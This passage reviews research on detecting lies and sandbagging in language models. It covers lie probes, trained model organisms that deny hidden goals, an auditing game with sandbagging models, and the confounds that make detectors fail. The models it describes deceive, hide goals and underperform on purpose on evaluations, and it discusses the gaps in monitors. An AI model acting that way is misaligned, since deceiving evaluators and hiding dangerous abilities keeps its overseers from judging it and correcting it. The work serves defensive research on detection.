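A model can also lie because a situation gives it a reason to. Ordinary training produces these lies, though no researcher trained them in deliberately. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and then either told it to deceive or only described an incentive to do so. The table shows how well probes transferred between the two conditions.

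| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.893 | 0.918 |

By this measure, instructed lies are a usable but slightly poor substitute for spontaneous ones. The figure in the last row is for the combination that worked best, a probe fitted at the end of the prompt and applied to the reply. A probe trained on instructed lies to separate fabrication, omission and honesty transferred much worse. It correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

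*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger drop. Its detectors separated instructed lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the models told without instruction. At the cut-off used, the detector caught 9% of these uninstructed lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter model.

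Both studies tested Llama models of about 70 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. Luikham's scenarios all gave the model a motive to deceive, and a filtering step selected the replies, which may have left clearer lies. Whatever the reason, probes with near-perfect scores on instructed lies ranged from catching most spontaneous lies to missing nearly all of them.

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar gap when they fine-tuned models to detect lies instead of training probes on their activations. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about transcripts of their own lies, using half of the types of lie for training and testing on all of them. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training, but on the others it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. Combining more datasets did not help.

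Detectors transferred between tasks that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that hid their skill at chess, since both involve a claimed inability. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing to detect in some of these lies. In one setting, the prompt taught the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chose a wrong option that had a star and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no access to the reason for the choice, the model is making up a reason, and no amount of training on its self-reports would reveal a concealed one.

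### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared instructed and trained lies most directly, testing the same four detectors on both. For instructed lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally and combined them with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. They ran about 5,000 examples on each of 31 open-weight models, which had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters.

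For trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some are the models described earlier, which conceal a belief about the user's gender. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety or flatter users who seem to work at Anthropic. Each model writes about the behaviour in its reasoning and denies it when asked.

Two of the detectors are probes. The one they call the Apollo probe follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other is their own Did-You-Lie probe. To train the Did-You-Lie probe, they instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and ask it which country a famous city is in. They then ask "Did you lie in the last message?" and fit the probe on activations at the yes or no. An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "no", so the probe cannot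 succeed by reading only which word the model is giving. This training method resembles mixed fitting in the secret-bit game.

A third detector follows the reply with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and checks the probabilities of the answers for a pattern. The last is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, except for the system prompt.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lies were instructed, but not when training produced the lies. The table gives medians.

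| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe scored trained lies above honest answers about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, close to chance. Much of this failure came from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. If it also flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test, its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 5% of the lies. The same calculation gives 31% for the Did-You-Lie probe.

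The detectors could have failed because training changed how the model represents a lie, or because a denied belief about gender differs from a wrong answer to a trivia question. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model the gender secret as an instruction. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its weaker results on the trained versions point to fine-tuning as the cause. This comparison covers only one base model and the two behaviours that concern the user's gender, so it cannot show that training has the same effect on other lies.

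### The judge that reads the reasoning

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, well above the probes. Part of that lead comes from selecting lies for the test by their reasoning. The judge would have missed lies that left no trace in the reasoning, but such lies had little chance of being included.

Results on instructed lies confirm that the judge depends heavily on written reasoning. It scored at least 0.95 on many models that reason before answering, but only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.60 on Gemma-3-27B, which answer without reasoning first. Cooney and colleagues also never told the models to hide their intentions from the judge.

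### What a weak detector is good for

Under the weak hope, a detector only has to help auditors find bad behaviour, and one with an AUROC of 0.75 could do that when combined with other evidence. One argument for aiming no higher is that bad behaviour does the same harm whatever the model believes. A model may also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it. Even a perfect lie detector would then find nothing, and auditors would have to look for the goal directly.

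The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous plans may require a model to stay aware of its goal across many conversations. A single harmful act might be a mistake, but evidence that the model knowingly holds a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is out of reach for current methods, and Bayes' rule shows how far. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. The model denies the goal, and a detector that catches 31% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers does not flag the denial. The chance that the model has the goal falls only to 41%. For it to fall to 5%, the detector would have to miss no more than about 5% of such lies. Asking again would help only if the detector's misses were independent, and a detector that misses a lie once may well miss it every time.

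### What a transcript gives away

A test of a probe is most informative when nobody could spot the lie by reading the text, but that condition is harder to meet than it seems. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by models that included fine-tuned liars, one of which claimed that Somalia is a type of pasta. EleutherAI, which led for most of the contest, reports that the organisers' three baseline probes averaged AUROCs of between 0.57 and 0.64. Its own detector reached 0.926 from text alone and 0.945 with access to the models' internals. EleutherAI later tried five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, and each probe ranked lies and honest answers in reverse on at least one dataset.

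EleutherAI then tested whether lies could be detected when every reply was identical. It selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with a sentence saying that the model did not know the answer. This denial was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three other models, acting as judges, still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge model could answer the question correctly predicted false denials even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so a judge can use its own ability to answer a question to estimate whether another model can answer it. A probe could exploit the same regularity, for example by detecting how familiar a question is.

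### Pressured answers and censored topics

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results for probes on lies that are not supposed to be detectable from the transcript. They trained their probes on the 163,016 transcripts described earlier, in which the model contradicts something in the conversation, and tested them on lies that depend on what the model believes. Their most elaborate design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange. They usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", set the model's reply to "Yes" and then to "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

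For one test, the researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts, and added a note saying that the answer key marks a particular option as correct. In the deceptive cases, the model switched to a wrong option and defended it without mentioning the key. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and set its reply to "Yes". That reply is false even if the note persuaded the model, so the test largely avoids the problem of changed beliefs.

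For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1, and the self-report baseline did about as well. With the cut-off set in advance for 5% false alarms, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of lies in most of the larger models and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest cases. On the two smallest models, the probe was useless at that cut-off and flagged many honest cases too.

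The model's settled answer to an MMLU question is often correct, so a reader who knows the subject can sometimes pass this test by seeing that the note is wrong and guessing that the model followed it. A high score could therefore reflect information about which option is right as well as what the model would have said.

The other test of this kind used 90 questions that the probes had not been trained on, about topics that Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters and on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, all four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. Self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3, so here the probes did better than self-report on at least some models.

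The test kept only answers that a judge from another developer rated above 90 or below 10 for falsehood, on a scale of 0 to 100. This excluded 81% to 92% of the answers and made the task easier. The honest answers in each model's test also came from only 2 to 22 questions, so a difference in subject could have helped the probes separate them from the lies. The judge did not check whether the model knew its answer was false, so the result is stronger evidence that probes can detect false official accounts than that they can detect when a model disbelieves its own answer.

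### The same denial from different models

The hidden-goal test comes closest to the ideal. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained and added one of their own. The new organism recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, whenever a business customer asks about renting graphics processors, but denies having this goal. They asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about other organisms' goals, where a denial is honest.

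The table shows results with the reasoning removed. The last two columns give the share of lies caught at a cut-off that flags at most 2% of honest denials.

| What the organism hides | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
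| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Promotes Bird Labs to business customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

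On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC is between 0.904 and 0.997. These scores are high given that no one could identify the lies from the denials alone and that the probe was trained almost entirely on other kinds of falsehood.

But self-report does equally well, with a median of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe, and each method is ahead on four organisms. The models deny their goals, but when asked whether they were truthful, they give a higher probability to admitting a lie after a false denial than after a true one. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can use this difference without training a probe. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the information exists, but weak evidence that a probe is needed to get it.

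Self-report will not work on every model. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours that it had never been trained to have, and it produced confessions to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

The Bird Labs organism provides a useful control because its hidden goal applies only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For users on the free tier, the same denial is true, and the probe flagged 2% of those denials, compared with 94% of the false ones. But it still tended to score the true denials of the Bird Labs goal above honest denials of other goals (AUROC 0.745). A perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 here, because all of these statements are honest. The subject of the question, or some trace of the goal, must have raised the scores, and may have done the same for the other organisms.

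The mathematics organism is the probe's one clear failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the organism's activations do not represent its goal when someone merely asks about it. A far more powerful tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80, which supports their suspicion. When they put a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer into the conversation before asking about the goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

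This fits their explanation, but it also changes the test. The deceptive transcripts now contain a visible example of the behaviour that the model denies, while the honest ones do not. A reader who can do the maths could catch the lie, and the probe was trained to find contradictions within a conversation. The 0.93 result shows that the probe can detect this lie when the text contains evidence of it, but not that it could detect a belief that the text doesn't reveal.

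### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Cooney and colleagues find that probes work poorly on models that learned to lie in training, while Hollinsworth and colleagues find that they work well on seven of the same kinds of model. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 is a balanced accuracy, while the axial probe's 0.91 is an AUROC. On the seven shared behaviours, the axial probe detected a median of 37% of lies at its 2% cut-off, which makes its balanced accuracy about 0.68. That is close to 0.65, even though Hollinsworth and colleagues set the cut-off on each organism's own honest answers and Cooney and colleagues had to use ordinary replies.

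A gap remains when both are measured by AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the organism's reasoning in the transcript for this comparison but removed it for their main results, which the last column averages.

| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe, reasoning kept | Axial probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, flattery, citations, self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
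| User's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The axial probe's advantage on the gender organisms disappears without the reasoning, in which the model writes that it knows the user's gender. The column without reasoning may put the axial probe at a slight disadvantage, since Cooney and colleagues let their models reason before answering the follow-up question. On the first four organisms, the advantage is large with or without the reasoning.

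The probes differ in both design and training data. The Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token and was trained on questions about cities, while the axial probe reads many tokens and layers and was trained on 28 families of falsehood. To estimate how much the design matters, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted single-layer linear probes on their own data. These reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The design therefore accounts for at least 0.09 of the total gap of 0.19. The more varied data and the remaining differences account for at most 0.11, and only if the best layer is used, which they chose from the test results. At the worst layer, the more varied data brought no improvement.

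The studies also differ in their models. Cooney and colleagues averaged over Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only Qwen 3.6, whose gender organisms acted on their trained belief more consistently. Both studies kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so this selection does not explain the gap between their results, but it may have made both sets of results too favourable. A model that spells out its goal just before denying it probably represents the goal more clearly in its activations than one that lies without first reasoning about it.

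### Trained lies that began as instructions

The lies in both studies are also closer to instructed lies than the word "trained" suggests. Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it. They recorded the model following this prompt, had GPT-5.5 tidy up the transcripts, and then trained the model to give the same replies without the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs organism to match a copy of the model that had the secret goal in its prompt.

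The organisms thus learned to imitate a model that was lying on instructions, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the organisms probably resemble that model. A model that learned during training that lying is rewarded might represent its lies differently. It might also have learned to keep signs of lying out of its activations and output probabilities, if those signs had reduced its reward. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their organisms to evade a detector, and they call this an important next step.

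## Can probes reveal ability that a model is hiding?

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Developers and government testers measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and rely partly on the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that hid such an ability could pass as harmless.

Sandbagging is a hard diverging case because an honest but weaker model would also get a difficult question wrong. The earlier example about the capital of Australia is easy because the sandbagger has the right answer. A sandbagger given a long maths problem might solve it and then change the final number, or it might write a plausible wrong solution without ever solving the problem, in which case there is no hidden answer for a probe to read.

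| The model | Ideal probe for the right answer | Ideal probe for the intention to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer and suppresses it | Finds it | Flags the model |
| Could work out the answer but doesn't | Finds nothing | Flags the model |
| Cannot work out the answer | Finds nothing | Does not flag the model |

An answer probe therefore cannot distinguish a model that is sandbagging by not trying from one that lacks the ability. An intention probe could, but it would not show how well the model can perform.

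### Suppressed answers and missing ones

Probes can sometimes recover information that a model withholds. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) used linear probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations for harmless text to predict what the model would say about various occupations once a prompt had bypassed its refusal. The predictions mostly correlated with the model's answers at around 0.7. But a stored association may be present in the activations whenever the occupation comes up, whereas a model has to work out the answer to a maths problem.

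Recovering the right answer with a probe does not prove that the model had worked it out. The probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered correct results even when the model's answers were wrong, but the probes may have read the numbers in the question from the activations and learned to do the arithmetic themselves.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied when the intention and the answer appear inside a model. They made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag on multiple-choice science questions. Some followed an instruction, some had learned to answer correctly only after a password, and some had earned rewards for wrong answers during evaluations. At each layer, the average activations when the model was honest minus the average when it sandbagged gave a direction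 *v*. While the model was sandbagging, they edited the activations *h* at a single layer:

h′ = h + (t − h · v)v,

where *v* has length 1 and *t* is the average position along it when the model is honest. The edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. If a model scored 90% when honest and 10% when sandbagging, a 96% recovery would bring it back to about 87%.

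In their account, early layers encode the intention to sandbag, and a later layer uses it to select an answer. In one run with Llama-3-8B, the edit worked at every layer from 11 to 19, but the activations began to cluster by the answer the model would give only near layer 22. A probe might therefore detect the intention before the model has selected an answer.

The recovery shows that these models still had the ability, but the right answer may not have been in their activations already, since the layers after the edit could have worked it out. The method also needs examples of the same model answering honestly, which an auditor may not have. It failed at every layer of a fourth type of sandbagger, whose activations changed in many directions at once, even though those models could still answer correctly when given the password.

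### The auditing game

In early experiments, the UK AI Security Institute got very positive results using probes on models instructed to sandbag in simple tasks. Later experiments left much room for improvement, according to *White Box Control at UK AISI*. The Institute then ran a blind test with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

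A red team of three or four people supplied five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test, to prove it had the hidden ability. The password could not contain help with the task. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

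The blue team had the models' weights, prompts, answers and scores, and could change the prompts and read the activations. For comparison, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model they knew was benign. They did not know the passwords or how the red team had trained the models, and the rules barred them from comparing the suspect models with one another. In the first phase of the final game, which gave them 160 person-hours, they also could not train the models. The rules barred the red team from training models against activation-based detectors, so the game does not show how well probes would work on models trained that way.

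In that phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, which led them to flag all three benign models. They were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but it was sandbagging on many of the tests. They correctly suspected Oak, which was sandbagging only on a cybersecurity test, but they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test.

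### Cedar and Oak

The blue team trained probes on examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done. These probes were arguably the most successful method of the first phase, and the blue team would have done somewhat better by trusting them.

On many tests, Cedar's deception scores in both the middle and last layers were clearly higher than its scores on ordinary conversations and higher than the benign reference model's scores. No other model showed such a consistent rise.

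After the game, Taylor and colleagues used the password to make a comparison that the blue team could not. The probe gave Cedar higher scores when it sandbagged than when it had the password, and higher scores than the original model from which the red team had trained it. The difference remained after they controlled for whether the answers were correct, so the probe was not simply detecting mistakes. Adding the password changes the prompt, but that cannot explain the difference from the original model, and fine-tuning alone cannot explain why the password lowered Cedar's scores.

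On one task, where Cedar had to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, the probe tended to give higher deception scores to games Cedar played correctly than to games in which it blundered because it was sandbagging. An auditor who used the scores to find the sandbagged games would have tended to pick the wrong ones. The probe may have done badly here because it was trained on statements, and a bad move is not a false statement.

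On Oak, the deception scores were no higher when the model sandbagged than when it had its password. The blue team could not see this during the game, but they instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether its deception scores rose as its performance fell. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team disregarded its probe.

This check creates diverging cases in the suspect model itself, and auditors can run it without knowing whether the model is already sandbagging. It can expose a probe that does not work, but passing it is weaker evidence that a probe does work, since probes that work on instructed lies often do worse on trained ones. Even after running such checks, the blue team remained unsure whether their probes were detecting what they were meant to detect.

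They also had trouble deciding what counted as a high score. Harmless habits of wording raised the scores of one benign model. Another looked deceptive when they compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but this effect disappeared in a later analysis with a larger and more varied set.

Training probes specifically on sandbagging did not help much. After the game, the researchers fitted probes to answers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave when told to sandbag or to do its best. Cedar's probe scores were higher than the reference model's on the cybersecurity test and tic-tac-toe, but not on a set of reasoning tasks where it was also sandbagging. Oak's probe scores were again the same with and without the password.

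It is unclear whether Oak intended to sandbag, so there may have been no intention for the probes to detect. Cooney and colleagues point out that the game's designers thought the models probably did not see themselves as sandbagging. Oak may have acquired a reflex instead. The game also cannot provide a detection rate, because it had only two sandbaggers, both trained from the same original model. Other evidence also suggests that deception probes have difficulty with sandbagging. The mathematics sandbagger was the hardest model organism for the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes trained on role-play usually scored sandbagging as less deceptive than honest answers in five small models (AUROC 0.157 to 0.273).

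Hidden ability proved easier to recover than to detect. In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models, and a single correct demonstration of a task raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity test by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. But training also raised one benign model's score on a science exam by 10 points, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

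### Recognising the model instead of the sandbagging

A detector can appear to find sandbagging when it has only learned to recognise a particular model. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that reads text, not activations. The detector embeds each answer and scores the embedding with a classifier trained on honest and deceptive text. It caught 89% of the sandbagging in a test that mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model.

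The classifier was also highly accurate at telling one model's honest answers from another's, where there was no deception to detect. If one model writes all the sandbagging answers and another writes all the honest ones, the labels "sandbagging" and "written by the first model" apply to exactly the same answers, so they are again perfectly aliased.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem with language models that act as monitors. The monitors' suspicion largely followed whether an answer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. A method that checks consistency across several wordings of the same question did better, catching 67% of sandbagging while flagging 5% of honest answers. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that lacks an ability tends to be confused in the same way each time, while a model that feigns weakness has to choose how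 to look weak, and its choices vary.

The 2% figure implies that a test of a probe should compare honest and sandbagging answers from the same model, though it does not measure how well activation probes work. The researchers also recommend controlling for correctness and checking what score a detector gets on two sets of honest answers. Taylor and colleagues met the first two conditions when they compared Cedar with and without its password.

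### Probes that detect fine-tuning

In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found a similar confound in activation probes. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-3B to fail maths word problems when the prompt contained a marker indicating an external audit. In one version, the marker cut accuracy from 50.5% to 2%. A probe trained to distinguish an earlier version from the unmodified Qwen also detected this one, with an AUROC of 1.000. But it also flagged at least 99% of the examples from two benign fine-tuned models, so it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

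For a fairer comparison, they trained a benign twin on the same prompts but with only correct answers. A probe fitted to this pair separated the two models perfectly and flagged at most 1.5% of the twin's examples. On three new pairs trained with the same methods, its AUROCs were 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489.

Training on four pairs and testing on the fifth worked better, with AUROCs from 0.762 to 1.000, but the probe flagged up to 65.5% of the benign examples. Soopal and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe should reach an AUROC of 0.9 and flag at most 10% of benign examples on at least four of the five pairs. The probe met both criteria on one pair, or on two when the training data included three kinds of benign model. One of the five "sandbaggers" had not learned to sandbag, since the marker lowered its score by only 4 points. Every probe therefore had some mislabelled examples in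 its training or test data, so the result may understate what probes can do.

Comparing a model with itself does not remove every confound either. Two of the four probes tested this way flagged a benign model that only changed the format of its answers when the marker was present. Cedar's password could also have changed something other than its sandbagging, so a full control would include a model that responds harmlessly to the same trigger.

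Probe performance can also depend on what the model writes. Soopal and colleagues cite work by Boxo, Neelappa and Raval in which the AUROC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intention in writing.

A different method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for groups of prompts on which a model's activations are unusual. It strongly flagged ordinary multiple-choice questions in a Gemma-2 model that had learned to sandbag on them. An auditor can use these flags to decide where to look, but a flag alone does not identify sandbagging, because the method also flagged prompts about grading in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

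Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, kept the weights the same and changed only the instructions. They measured how strongly the outputs of attention heads varied together over 400 exam questions, and grouped the most closely connected heads. In four models, and with four ways of forming the groups, connections within groups were always rarer when the model sandbagged. The drop was small, at 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all the connections a head could have, but it was larger than the change from rewording the honest instruction, which was at most 0.24 points.

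They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The heads therefore affect whether the model shows its ability. But to find them, the researchers first had to get the model to answer the same questions honestly, and an auditor who could do that would already know how well it can answer them.
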